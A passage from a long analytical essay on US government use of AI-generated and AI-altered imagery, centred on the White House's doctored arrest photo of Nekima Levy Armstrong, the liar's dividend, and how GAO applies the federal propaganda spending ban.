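Past campaigns also met resistance. In 1943 Congress sharply cut the domestic budget of the Office of War Information, the main wartime publicity agency, partly because some members thought it was promoting President Roosevelt.

### Memes and short videos

Few people read news releases, so a government that wants to be heard has to use formats people watch. ICE's arrest videos, for example, drew far more notice than its old public service announcements. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, told the Associated Press that AI-edited images were just the latest way to engage the part of Trump's base that spends a lot of time online, as Fortune reported.

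His explanation raises a problem for the defence because public money is supposed to pay for communication with the whole public, not just the president's base. Under the OECD's distinction, messages aimed at a party's supporters look more like political communication than public communication. A defender could say that every campaign chooses an audience, as when a health agency writes a leaflet for pregnant women. But the agency chooses them because they need the information, and the president's supporters have no greater need than his opponents to know how the government enforces immigration law.

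The move to short video doesn't explain the mockery either. In February 2025 the White House posted a video of shackled immigrants boarding planes and captioned it as ASMR, a genre of videos with soothing sounds. The footage was real. A video of the same length could have explained who was being deported and under what law. Ryan Milner, who studies internet culture at the College of Charleston, told NPR that angry comments are as useful as friendly ones to whoever posts such material, because "Attention is the currency." Henry also thought a fierce reaction helped because it spreads the post. High view counts therefore show that the style attracts attention, but they are much weaker evidence that people learned anything.

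### Translation and public-service messages

The benefit to the public is easiest to see in translation. A city could use AI to translate a flood warning into a dozen languages within minutes, including languages none of its press officers speak, and to record it for people who can't read. Small agencies that could never afford a film crew could make videos explaining how to apply for food aid. These uses would help people regardless of their opinion of the officials in charge.

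There is much less evidence of results. New York's calls in a cloned version of Mayor Adams's voice are the clearest American example, but no known published measurement shows whether they brought more people to the city's hiring events. A city could find out cheaply by randomly assigning households to receive either a translated call or the usual English one, then comparing attendance rather than counting calls made.

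Machine translation can also go wrong, and a mistake in an evacuation order could send people towards the danger. A fluent speaker should check urgent messages, which uses up some of the time and money saved. Adams's calls also led some residents to believe he spoke Mandarin. A short notice that software had produced the voice would not have made the information about jobs less useful. The case for cheap translation is strong, but it doesn't justify hiding the use of AI. It also has little to do with most of the federal posts that people have criticised, which translate nothing and offer no service.

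### Cartoons and realistic images

Nobody who saw the White House's *Rick and Morty* parody could have thought it showed Trump in a real scene. People have understood political caricature for centuries, and an obviously unreal style is a kind of disclosure. The defence that this is ordinary government communication is good for such pictures, at least against the charge that the image itself is a fake.

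A cartoonish image can still convey a false claim. Viewers could know that Hakeem Jeffries's sombrero was fake and still believe the video's false claim about the government shutdown. Defenders can fairly say that the claim would be just as false in a speech, so the fault lies with the claim rather than the software. But they then have to defend the claim itself, and they can't do that by calling the video a joke.

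The defence is weaker for the White House's altered photograph of the lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears. Dorr responded to critics by saying "the memes will continue." David Rand told the Associated Press that the purpose of this picture was "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons. Henry said that people who spend their lives online would recognise such an image as a meme at once, but their grandparents might ask the family about it "because it looks real". He was praising how well the images spread, but his remark also implies that some viewers will be unsure whether the event happened.

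The arguments for treating this as ordinary government communication don't depend on leaving people unsure whether a picture is real. The White House could have explained the arrest to the same audience with the original photograph or an obvious cartoon. Even so, a court might well treat the altered picture as government speech, because the doctrine depends on who controls a message, not on whether it is true. Any remedy would then have to come from another law or from voters, who would first need to know that the tears were fake.

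## The cases against: false evidence and unequal power

Critics of official AI images often treat two objections as one. The first is that a government corrupts public evidence when it publishes realistic fakes. The second is that a government has too much power to persuade, whatever tools it uses. If a village council posts a doctored photo of a critic to its forty followers, mainly the first objection applies. If a government spends $20 million of taxpayers' money on a truthful, openly labelled advertising campaign praising its president, only the second applies. Both apply to the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, because the same government had arrested her and was prosecuting her.

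### The arrest and the two photographs

On Sunday 18 January 2026, protesters interrupted a service at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota. More than 3,000 federal agents had come to the area for an immigration crackdown, and eleven days earlier an ICE agent had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The protesters chose this church because one of its pastors was also acting field director of ICE's St Paul office, according to *Beware* (2026), a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

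The following Thursday, agents arrested Levy Armstrong and two other people. Prosecutors charged them under a 1994 law that Congress passed after violent protests at abortion clinics and that also covers places of worship. Agents had first tackled and detained the wrong woman, Satara Strong-Allen, who is about six inches shorter and 15 years younger than Levy Armstrong. She suffered a concussion, according to News From The States' *Federal agents arrested the wrong Black woman* (2026).

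Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest on X that morning. It showed Levy Armstrong in handcuffs with a blank expression, beside an agent with a blurred face. About half an hour later, the White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was sobbing. EFF noted that her skin was also darker. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots".

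The blur over the agent's face was obvious, but viewers had no indication that Levy Armstrong's face had also been changed. The picture was highly realistic and had no watermark or other sign of editing, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. It had roughly 2.5 million views on X by that afternoon.

### How the change came to light

The simplest proof that the picture had been altered was the version in Noem's own post. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, laid the White House version over hers and concluded that the White House's had been manipulated, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that image searches found no copy of the crying version online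 before the White House posted it. Within hours, the White House confirmed to a CNN reporter that the picture was altered.

Its officials did not apologise. Dorr gave his reply about the memes, and the spokeswoman Abigail Jackson mocked people for asking whether someone had digitally altered the picture. In their replies, neither explained who had altered it or how.

The picture was certainly altered, probably with generative AI, but the use of AI is unconfirmed. The Intercept ran the picture through SynthID, which detects a hidden signal that Google's AI tools leave in images. The first test indicated that someone had used Google's AI to manipulate the picture, but a later test indicated that it was authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. The New York Times found signs of manipulation using a detector from Resemble.AI, but editing without AI can also leave such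 signs.

The critics were lucky that Noem had posted the original. Without it, Farid could not have overlaid the two pictures, and anyone who relied on SynthID could have got either answer. Levy Armstrong also had her own video of the arrest, which she released the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was there, described her as calm and dignified. Many people have neither a video nor a lawyer present when they are arrested, and a false official picture of them would be much harder to refute.

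Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told the Daily Herald that the image "moved us to a new level of manipulative propaganda" because the change was subtle and the result plausible. People exposed the fake on the same day, which a defender could cite as evidence that it failed, but the exposure did not reach every viewer. Nobody knows how many of the 2.5 million views came from people who never learned that the tears were false.

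### When the government both prosecutes and publishes

Jurors are supposed to decide a case on what they see and hear in court. The defence lawyer Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that the altered picture made Levy Armstrong look "weak and scared", which some people might interpret as guilt. Jurors often judge a person's feelings by her face, so the false tears amount to false evidence about how she felt.

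The press can also prejudice a jury. In 1994 *Time* magazine drew wide criticism for darkening the police photograph of O. J. Simpson on its cover. But *Time* was not prosecuting Simpson, while in Levy Armstrong's case one branch of government chose the charge, made the arrest, and published the original photograph and then the false one.

Professional rules address part of this problem. The American Bar Association tells prosecutors and their associates to avoid public comments likely to increase condemnation of the accused, according to Martucci in the Minnesota Reformer article *Experts*. Justice Department regulations also forbid its officials to give opinions on a defendant's guilt, or to release a defendant's photograph unless that serves a law enforcement purpose. These rules do not clearly cover the altered picture, because a White House press aide is neither a prosecutor nor a Justice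 Department official. Lichtman thought the White House and the Justice Department were not really separate in this case, because the White House controlled the attorney general who was responsible for the arrest.

Two other Minnesota cases show how judges treat official posts about defendants. Both concern posts from 28 January 2026 in which Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced the arrest of 16 "Minnesota rioters" and shared names and booking photographs. Nobody alleged that the pictures were altered or made with AI.

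One of the 16, Joshua Doyle, asked the court to order Bondi to delete her posts and to stop the government from making further statements about him. Magistrate Judge Elsa Bullard refused in May, according to the law professor Eugene Volokh's *Court Refuses to Order Pam Bondi to Delete Tweeted Booking Photos* (2026). She held that Doyle had to show that the trial would actually be unfair, and that two posts were far less than the long press campaigns courts had tolerated. Careful questioning of potential jurors could deal with any prejudice, and deleting the posts would achieve little if others had already copied them.

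In June, Judge John Tunheim permanently dismissed the case against Nasra Ahmed, another of the 16. Agents had said that she spat in an officer's face after an officer was hit by an egg. A judge had sealed the complaint against her, and Bondi posted about the arrests about an hour before the court unsealed it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Dismissing Case With Prejudice* (2026) gives three reasons for the dismissal: the government had not explained why it wanted to drop the charge, it seemed to be avoiding an order to hand over evidence, and its conduct at the start of the case suggested harassment. On the last point, Tunheim found that the posts had violated the sealing order, had probably broken Justice Department policy, and had "undermined the presumption of innocence".

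The rulings are compatible because Doyle asked the court to prevent future harm but could not prove it would occur, while Tunheim used the posts as evidence of how the government had already behaved. Levy Armstrong's lawyers would therefore probably gain more by using the altered photograph to show bad faith than by arguing that no jury could now be fair.

Bullard's remedy would also work less well for an undisclosed fake. A judge can ask potential jurors whether they have read about a case, but someone who saw the tears and never learned they were fake might sincerely say they have an open mind. Experiments also suggest that a warning would not fully undo the impression.

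### The photograph's effect in court

Levy Armstrong's lawyers cited the altered photograph in a motion to loosen the conditions of her release, according to Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*. Co-defendants released a week later faced no such restrictions, and the lawyers suggested this might be because the photograph, among other events, had shown the court the government's bad faith.

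The prosecution grew to 38 defendants, who have all pleaded not guilty. In November 2026 a federal court in St Paul began hearing more than 60 motions, including requests to dismiss the charges, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026). In one motion, defendants argue that the prosecution is selective or vindictive. Levy Armstrong called the charges "a clear targeted attack."

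The journalist Don Lemon, who had been reporting from the church, is a co-defendant. The White House celebrated his arrest by posting his picture with the words "When life gives you lemons". His lawyers cite that post and years of insults from Trump in *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution*. They also argue that the government is no longer entitled to the "presumption of regularity", the courts' assumption that officials have acted properly. If judges accept this, official mockery could make it harder for the government to win cases.

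Lawyers disagree about how much the posts will matter. Ron Kuby, a veteran civil rights lawyer, told The Intercept that the altered picture would not lead a judge to dismiss the charges or impose any meaningful penalty. He was more outraged that the government had turned a simple disorderly conduct case into a federal one for propaganda. Ken White, a defence lawyer in Los Angeles, doubted that the conduct in the church violated the 1994 law, but he thought selective or vindictive prosecution would be harder to prove.

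A separate defamation suit would also be difficult. Levy Armstrong might count as a public figure, in which case she would have to show that the publisher knew the picture was false or didn't care whether it was. A legal expert named Goldman told Gizmodo that presenting a fictionalised photo as true might meet that test, but he wasn't sure she would win. Federal law also generally bars libel claims against the government, and the government can usually take its employees' place as defendant when they are sued for libel over their official work.

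### The liar's dividend

A government that publishes fakes can also make people doubt real recordings. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described how a speaker can benefit from that doubt, and called the benefit the liar's dividend. Once realistic fakes are common enough for the public to know about them, a speaker embarrassed by a genuine recording can call it a fake. Most viewers can't check, and those who like the speaker have a reason to believe the denial. The accuser then has to prove that the recording is real, and many people have lost interest by the time the proof arrives. The speaker needs no technical skill, and the excuse can be plausible even if all the earlier fakes were about other people.

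In September 2025 a reporter asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI, although his press office had already treated the video as real and explained that a contractor was doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. He was at least half joking, but he had accurately described the liar's dividend. A year earlier he had claimed that Kamala Harris used AI to invent a crowd at one of her campaign stops, although the crowd was real.

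In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether the tactic works. In five experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling a report misinformation won back more support than silence or an apology, and it worked across party lines. It worked against written reports but did little against video. The false claims didn't reduce people's general trust in the media. However, the team ran the experiments before anyone could make a convincing video from a typed request. As viewers learn how easy that has become, calling a video fake may start to work too.

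The same doubt can also hurt honest officials. In October 2025, during a dispute over a video, Homeland Security said it had not altered the footage. Listeners can't tell from a denial alone whether it is true, so its value depends on the speaker's record. Three months later the White House altered a photograph that the department's own secretary had posted, and anyone who doubts a Homeland Security video can now cite that alteration. The denial also covered only changes made by the department. An agency can truthfully say it did not alter a clip that someone else had already altered, and unaltered footage can still mislead if its caption is false.

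Farid gave the example of American strikes on boats that the government said were carrying drugs from Venezuela. The public knew about the strikes largely from official videos, and when only the government has filmed an event, its word may be most of the evidence available. Farid told the Daily Herald that after the altered arrest photograph, people would ask, "why should we believe anything you say?" Venezuela's communications minister had already suggested in September 2025 that one of the strike videos was made with AI, although Reuters' first checks found no sign of manipulation.

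Some doubt about official pictures is healthy, because citizens who believed every one would be easy to deceive. Doubt does damage when people cannot tell which pictures deserve it and believe whatever suits their side. An obvious cartoon does little to cause this, but the altered arrest photograph does more because it looks exactly like the unaltered ones that police and agencies publish every day.

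### What the state has that its rivals lack

Even a government that never publishes fakes has advantages over nearly everyone else who wants to persuade the public. These advantages predate AI, but AI makes some of them more useful.

Public money is a government's most obvious advantage. A political party has to convince donors to pay for its messages, but a government can use taxes, which people must pay whether or not they agree. Levy Armstrong, like any taxpayer, helped pay for the account that mocked her. A government also has permanent staff, such as ICE's media team, and its accounts keep their followers when a new administration takes over.

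Governments also have the advantage of official credibility. People have good reasons to believe a government account's posts about a storm or contaminated food, and they may extend that trust to its posts about an arrest. Americans' trust in the federal government is low overall, so the advantage is probably greatest among the president's supporters. But even opponents tend to assume that a photograph of an arrest shows what happened.

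The state also holds personal data that people were required to provide, such as tax, benefit and immigration records. A language model could use these records to write a different message for each household, praising a tax cut to one and a new clinic to another. No evidence has emerged that US agencies have combined their records with generative AI in this way, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how they share records, though with many exceptions. But the government can demand data that a rival could not. *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* says that a magistrate judge rejected a search warrant application for details of his YouTube subscribers because they were irrelevant to any crime, and that investigators then used a customs summons to request subscriber details for ten YouTube accounts, including his. The motion describes this as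 part of an investigation, not an attempt to persuade the subscribers.

Finally, governments can create the events they publicise. A critic of immigration policy can generate a picture of an arrest, but only the government can order a real arrest, choose the day and bring a camera. It can also withhold the records that would let others check its account.

### Why manufactured consent counts for less

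The democratic objection starts from the idea that a government has a right to rule because the people have agreed to it, mainly through elections. Their agreement is meaningful only if they could have refused, and if they formed their opinions with some independence from the officials who wanted their approval. If those officials used public resources to produce the opinions, the approval is partly the officials' own work. It is like a reference letter that an applicant has drafted for the referee to sign, which may be accurate but gives the employer less information than one the referee wrote alone.

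The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote of the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922), and the legal scholar Mark Yudof developed the idea in *When Government Speaks* (1983). Yudof feared that officials could falsify consent by shaping the public judgement that is supposed to control them. He still accepted that officials must speak, because a government has to teach children, report facts and explain its decisions. He doubted that judges could separate leadership from indoctrination case by case. He relied more on legislatures to limit what executives spend on persuasion, and on dividing power so that no single official voice dominates.

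Helen Norton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, gives the courts a larger role in *The Government's Speech and the Constitution* (2019). She separates the question of whether the government is the speaker, which decided most of the Supreme Court's cases on the subject, from the question of whether the government's own words violate someone's constitutional rights. She argues that some official lies do violate those rights, as when they deprive a person of liberty or silence critics, because they can then have the same effect as a law or a police order. The White House was plainly the speaker when it posted the altered photograph, so the difficult question is whether the post violated Levy Armstrong's rights. She would have to show that the false tears did more than humiliate her, for example by damaging her trial or frightening other people out of protesting.

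Yudof's argument faces a serious difficulty, because parents, churches, employers, advertisers and television also influence what people think and want. Public opinion was never free of influence, even before governments began to interfere. The argument might also be too broad. A campaign against smoking uses public money and official credibility to change people's minds, and most people would rather have it than leave the subject to tobacco companies.

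The best reply is that campaigns against smoking or for seat belts do not keep any official in office, whereas praise for a president helps the person who controls the campaign. Policy messages fall in between, since a video in favour of deportations promotes both a lawful programme and the politicians who chose it. The objection is therefore strongest close to an election and when the message is about the officials themselves. It also depends partly on how far such messages move opinion, since a message that changes no one's mind does not make the public's consent less meaningful.

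### Whether rivals can answer with the same tools

Defenders can reply that generative AI makes the contest between governments and citizens more equal, because cheap production helps people who could never afford film crews and illustrators the most. They are right about production, since a student with a laptop can now answer an official video within the hour.

Critics have already used the software. In August 2025 the press office of Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, attracted a lot of attention by parodying Trump's online style, including his capital letters and AI images. This also offers some support for Yudof's hope that divided government would produce competing official voices. But Newsom runs the most populous state and has his own official press office, so his success is little evidence of what a tenants' group or an arrested protester could do.

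Easier production also leaves other inequalities in place. If anyone can make a good video, having one is no longer much of an advantage, and audience, apparent credibility and inside information matter more. The government is strong in all three. Levy Armstrong could have answered with an AI picture of Noem in tears, but it would have reached fewer people and would not have looked like an official record. It could also have hurt her in court, where she was the one facing charges. Her real video was a better answer because it was evidence, and it would be less useful if everyone replied to fakes with more fakes.

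Another reply is that power changes hands, so each party will get to use the official accounts. This may be fair to the two main parties over a few decades. It is less fair to small parties, which may never govern, or to citizens who support no party and pay for the messages of both sides. It also doesn't help a defendant who is tried while the government that mocked her is still in office.

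## What the US ban on propaganda spending covers

Mark Yudof hoped that legislatures would limit what executives spend on persuasion. The US Congress has tried to do so since 1951 with the propaganda rider. The rider doesn't mention AI, and GAO has issued no known decision on AI-made material. But GAO's decisions on pamphlets, television and early social media give a fairly good idea of which AI posts would violate the rider.

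### The wording and its origin

The ban for fiscal year 2026 is Section 718 of the law that funds the Treasury and the White House, among others. It bars agencies from using public money, directly or through a contractor, for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless Congress has authorised it, according to Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026). The package containing it became law on 3 February 2026, according to Legilist's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026). Because the ban is part of a yearly law, Congress has to keep renewing it.

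The ban covers money from "this or any other Act", so it applies to every agency with a yearly budget. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, argues that it also covers money from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law. The ban applies only "within the United States", so other laws govern messages meant for foreigners. It exempts publicity that Congress authorises, which lets Congress order a campaign, as it did in 2003 when it told the health department to publicise new Medicare drug benefits.

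Complaints about persuasion and waste led to the first version of the ban. The Justice Department's *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004) quotes the 1951 congressional debates. An article that one senator placed in the record accused the Social Security Administration of promoting "socialized medicine". A congressman complained that the Agriculture Department had brought farm representatives to Minneapolis at public expense to hear the secretary promote his plan. Others ridiculed federal pamphlets on vagrant cats and on eating fish for breakfast.

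Opponents replied that the amendment was too vague, and one feared it might block a film teaching schoolchildren about atomic energy. Representative Smith, who sponsored it in the House, thought members could easily tell propaganda from "educational matter". Congress never defined the difference, so GAO has had to decide case by case.

### GAO's three tests

Because agencies may explain and defend their policies, GAO treats only three kinds of message as forbidden: self-praise, purely partisan material and covert propaganda.

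GAO calls an agency's self-praise "self-aggrandisement". Its test dates from 1952 and covers publicity that tends to emphasise the importance of an agency, its officials or its activities, especially if the obvious purpose is puffery. An agency can say many good things about its work without failing the test. In *Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), GAO cleared posts in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that "our new rule" protected clean water and everything that depended on it, including the neighbourhood grocery store. The rule was the EPA's own, and GAO concluded that the agency was not trying to win praise for itself. It is less clear how the test applies when a department glorifies the president, who is an official but not one of the department's own.

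Material is purely partisan if it has no connection with an agency's official work, or if the agency designed it to help a party or candidate. Protect Democracy gives the example of an Education Department contract for a study of news coverage that assessed, among other things, whether "the Bush Administration/the GOP" came across as committed to education. The department had no official reason to pay for research on a party's image.

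Messages that mix official information with party politics are harder to judge. In March 2026 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, reportedly sent airports a video blaming long waits on a "Democrat shutdown". House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked GAO to review it. Common Cause (2025), a watchdog group, had made a similar request about an earlier Homeland Security video. Neither video is known to be AI-made, and GAO is not known to have answered either request. Warning passengers about long waits is official work, so the TSA could argue that its video was not purely partisan. If GAO accepted that, any agency could make a partisan attack lawful by attaching it to a useful notice. GAO could prevent this by asking whether the agency added the blame to help a party.

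Propaganda is covert when an agency hides its role from the people it wants to reach. The test goes back to a 1978 decision about the Office of Consumer Affairs, which had prepared editorials for newspapers to print. In 1986 GAO objected to editorials by the Small Business Administration in favour of President Reagan's plan to move the agency into another department. The newspapers knew where the editorials came from, but their readers would not have. A year later GAO found that the State Department had broken the rule by paying consultants to write newspaper articles supporting its policy in Central America.

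A message can be lawful under all three tests and still be misleading. GAO's *Medicare Prescription Drug, Improvement, and Modernization Act of 2003* (2004) concerned a flyer and advertisements about the new drug benefits. Democrats said they were so misleading that they broke the ban, according to Government Executive's *Despite 'omissions,' GAO says HHS Medicare ads are legal* (2004). The campaign did not mention that people would have to pay for the new discount cards, or that premiums would be higher for those who signed up late. GAO acknowledged the omissions but found the campaign lawful, giving the Department of Health and Human Services "substantial deference" because Congress had told the department to inform the public.

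GAO was equally lenient under a Democratic president. It cleared a brochure about President Obama's health law, though it noted that the brochure overstated some of the law's benefits (GAO 2010).

### The television news stories of 2004 and 2005

In early 2004 the health department sent television stations three videos about the new Medicare benefits, two in English and one in Spanish. Each contained loose footage, title cards and a complete news story, with an introduction the station's presenter could read. The English stories ended with "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." Ryan worked for a subcontractor of the department. By 12 February, stations had shown all or part of the videos 53 times, according to California Healthline's *Bush Administration Video News Releases To Promote New Medicare Law Illegal*.

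Stations had an incentive to use such stories because doing so saved them the cost of making their own, as GAO's *Video News Releases* (2005) explains. The department told the stations who had made the videos, but the stories did not identify their source to viewers. In May 2004 GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2004) concluded that the complete stories were covert propaganda. GAO did not object to the loose footage and title cards, because these were for the stations, which knew their source. It also accepted that the stories' content would have been lawful if they had named the department. In January 2005 GAO reached the same conclusion about news stories from the White House drug control office.

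The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, disagreed in July 2004. It noted that the rider bans "propaganda" and argued that an agency breaks the rule only if it both hides its role and promotes a point of view. Dictionaries supported this reading, and GAO's earlier covert propaganda cases had all involved advocacy. The practice was also common. In 2000 the Centers for Disease Control had distributed an unattributed news story about smoking that ended with a similar sign-off, and members of Congress produced video news releases of their own.

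The Justice Department's argument about the word "propaganda" is good, but it assumes that the videos were purely informational, which is doubtful. GAO had found that they described the benefits favourably and left out much the same things as the advertisements. Viewers who think an independent reporter chose the facts have less reason to wonder what is missing, so GAO's reading protects them better.

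Congress responded in 2005 with a clause in an emergency spending law that barred agencies from paying for prepackaged news stories unless each story included a clear notice, in its text or audio, that the agency had prepared or funded it. The clause would apply whether the newsreader was an actor or AI-generated, and notifying only the television station would not be enough. But it covers only news stories, so the Justice Department could still use its narrower reading to defend other messages with a hidden source.

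### The Thunderclap message

In 2014 the EPA wanted public support for a proposed rule on which streams and wetlands the Clean Water Act protects. It used Thunderclap, a website that posted one message on many people's social media accounts at the same time. The agency's message began "Clean water is important to me" and expressed support for "EPA's efforts". The EPA set a target of 500 supporters, and on 29 September Thunderclap posted the message on 980 accounts, with a potential audience of about 1.8 million people.

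GAO found that this was covert propaganda. The EPA argued that it had hidden nothing, because its name was on the page where people signed up, and the message mentioned the agency and linked to its website. GAO answered that the supporters were only passing the message on to its real audience, their friends and followers, who would think a friend had decided to speak up for the EPA. GAO did not think it mattered that the supporters may have agreed with the message. It had already ruled against the Education Department for paying a commentator to praise a law that he sincerely supported.

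The message was bland, so a reader who thought a friend had written it was harmed little by the mistake. The more serious problem was that hundreds of people seemed to have spoken up independently. Anyone who saw the message twice might have noticed the identical wording, but an agency could now remove that clue by having a language model write a different version for each supporter. The messages would still be covert under GAO's test.

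GAO cleared another EPA campaign, #DitchtheMyth, that also gave people prewritten posts to share. Each post ended with the agency's Twitter handle, @EPAWater, and the graphics carried its logo. GAO considered this enough to show readers that the words came from EPA. It also noted that ordinary reposts and retweets generally show who wrote the original.

Agencies have more freedom when they help supporters without telling them exactly what to say. In 2009 GAO cleared the Defense Department, which had given talking points and trips to retired officers who appeared in the media as military analysts. The department hoped they would speak well of its war policies but had not hired them to deliver a particular message. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably brief friendly influencers and let them make their own AI videos.

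### What a GAO finding can compel

GAO can't fine anyone or take down a post. Its 2004 opinion on the Medicare videos did "not carry the force of law", according to Roll Call's *HHS Erred on Videos, GAO Finds* (2004). GAO belongs to the legislative branch, and the Justice Department holds that the executive branch need not follow GAO's legal opinions. Farsetta reported on the website PR Watch that Mark McClellan, who ran Medicare, dismissed GAO's finding before a Senate committee and said the Justice Department's view was binding on him.

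If an agency is found to have spent money on banned propaganda, it must report a violation of the Antideficiency Act to the president and Congress, because the act forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not given them. Officials who break the act can be suspended or dismissed, and those who do so knowingly and wilfully face up to two years in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it may not agree that anyone broke the law.

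Generative AI reduces the sums involved, but a violation is still unlawful when the sum is small. According to Protect Democracy, GAO has advised, when enforcing similar restrictions, that there is no minimum amount and that even a retweet uses agency resources. A smaller sum does make the resulting report less embarrassing. GAO told the EPA to work out what Thunderclap had cost, although the EPA did not track staff time by project, and the cost of an AI image that takes an officer ten minutes would be even harder to calculate.

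GAO also tends to answer too late to affect a campaign. A senator asked about Thunderclap in June 2015 and got an answer that December, more than a year after the message went out. Some cases take much longer. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) found that the department had broken a different spending ban when it created its Disinformation Governance Board four years earlier, under the Biden administration. By then most of the five-year period for prosecution had passed.

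On 1 October 2026, about a month before the election, two House Democrats asked GAO to investigate the government-paid television advertisements (Anderson, 2026, *Your Tax Dollars at Work*). A court can act faster than GAO, and later that month a federal judge ordered the government to pull three advertisements, though she declined to pull several others (Neumeister and Swenson, 2026, *Judge orders 3 taxpayer-funded Trump administration ads to be pulled from TV*).

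### Election and lobbying laws

Separately from the rider's limits on spending, the Hatch Act of 1939 forbids most federal employees to campaign while on duty or to use their official position to influence an election. The president and vice president are exempt. The Office of Special Counsel, a federal watchdog, investigates complaints, but the president decides on any punishment for officials confirmed by the Senate.

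The office has been cautious about acting against official messages. During the government shutdown of 2025, many departments blamed congressional Democrats in website banners and in the automatic email replies of employees on leave. In September 2026 the office declined to discipline the agencies, though it warned against "derogatory" messages (Newhouse, 2026, *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*). A month earlier it had filed complaints against two federal employees, while a watchdog group said senior officials had gone unpunished for "glaring violations" (Newhouse, 2026, *'Glaring violations' of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials*). None of this material is known to be AI-made.

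The employees' right to free speech proved more effective against the email replies. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered the Education Department to stop putting the partisan text in them because it violated that right, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Ordered to Halt Some Blame-Democrats Emails* (2025). He wrote that political officials could blame whomever they liked but couldn't make civil servants do it for them. The ruling would not help against an AI-generated spokesperson, because it has no right to free speech.

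Another rider bans grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact members of Congress about a pending bill. The Anti-Lobbying Act covers some of the same conduct. GAO found that the EPA had broken the rider with two links in a blog post about surfers and brewers who needed clean water. The links led to environmental groups' pages that asked readers to write to Congress while several bills against the agency's rule were pending. The EPA said it was not responsible for other people's websites, but GAO held it responsible for choosing to link to them. An agency may still give its opinion of a bill. An AI cartoon that praised one would probably be lawful, but it would be illegal if it also told viewers to call their senators.

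### Four invented posts

Suppose the Labor Department wants to promote an apprenticeship programme. It considers four posts, all made with generative AI.

| Invented post | Which test it fails | Likely result under the rider |
|---|---|---|
| A cartoon of a welder on the department's account, labelled as AI-made | None | Lawful |
| A realistic video on the same account, with no AI label, of crowds of apprentices entering a factory that doesn't exist | Probably none | Probably lawful |
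| A clip praising the programme, which paid influencers post without naming the department | Covert propaganda | Unlawful |
| A clip on the department's account telling viewers to vote against the party that opposed the programme | Purely partisan | Unlawful |

The cartoon would be lawful even without the label, because the rider doesn't require agencies to disclose how they made a picture. It would be legally riskier if it showed the labour secretary as a superhero, because that looks like self-praise.

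The influencers' clip closely resembles the Education Department's paid commentary. It would be unlawful even if every word were true and the influencers sincerely liked the programme. The department could fix this by requiring each post to say who paid for the clip. If the clip only explained how to apply, the Justice Department might defend it as information even without that notice, but GAO would still call it covert.

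The call to vote against a party is the easiest case to judge. It would probably also break the Hatch Act, and the employees who made it could lose their jobs. A department that wanted to help the president's party would be more likely to leave out the call to vote and blame the other party for a shortage of apprenticeships. It could then claim that it was explaining its policy.

### Fabrication by a named agency

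The factory video is the most deceptive of the four posts, because it shows viewers something that never happened, but it probably passes all of GAO's tests. Viewers know that the department published it, so the department's role isn't hidden. The video promotes a programme rather than a party, and GAO allows agencies to praise their programmes. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong probably wouldn't violate the rider either, because it appeared on an official account, did not praise the White House and did not mention a party.

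GAO might still be willing to act against a complete fabrication. The Medicare advertisements and the 2010 brochure left things out or exaggerated, but they described real programmes. GAO deferred to the health department because the department had a duty to inform people, and showing people a factory that does not exist does not inform them. McClellan himself said the news stories were legal only "so long as the information was accurate".

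In a 2004 opinion, the Justice Department suggested that a message might need less propagandistic content to violate the propaganda rider when an agency hides its role than when it discloses it. This implies that a message could be unlawful even if the agency signed it. But neither GAO nor the Justice Department is known to have applied the rider to a signed message just because it was false.

An invented testimonial would be easier to challenge than an invented factory. Suppose the department's video showed an AI-generated woman saying the programme had changed her life. Viewers would know the department had posted it, but they might think she was a real apprentice speaking for herself. GAO has objected before when agencies wrote opinions and presented them as those of independent people. The department could reply that advertisers have always used actors and that its name was on the account.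 GAO might accept this if the video was obviously an advertisement, but it would have more reason to object if the video looked like an interview.

Requiring GAO to check the truth of everything agencies publish would draw it into political arguments. Much of what agencies say about their policies is open to dispute, and members of Congress would ask for a ruling whenever they disliked a claim. It is usually easier to establish whether a photograph shows a real event than whether a policy works. Congress could therefore require agencies to disclose realistic synthetic media, as it required them in 2005 to disclose their role in news stories, without creating the same problem.

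## The 2026 lawsuits over government-paid advertisements

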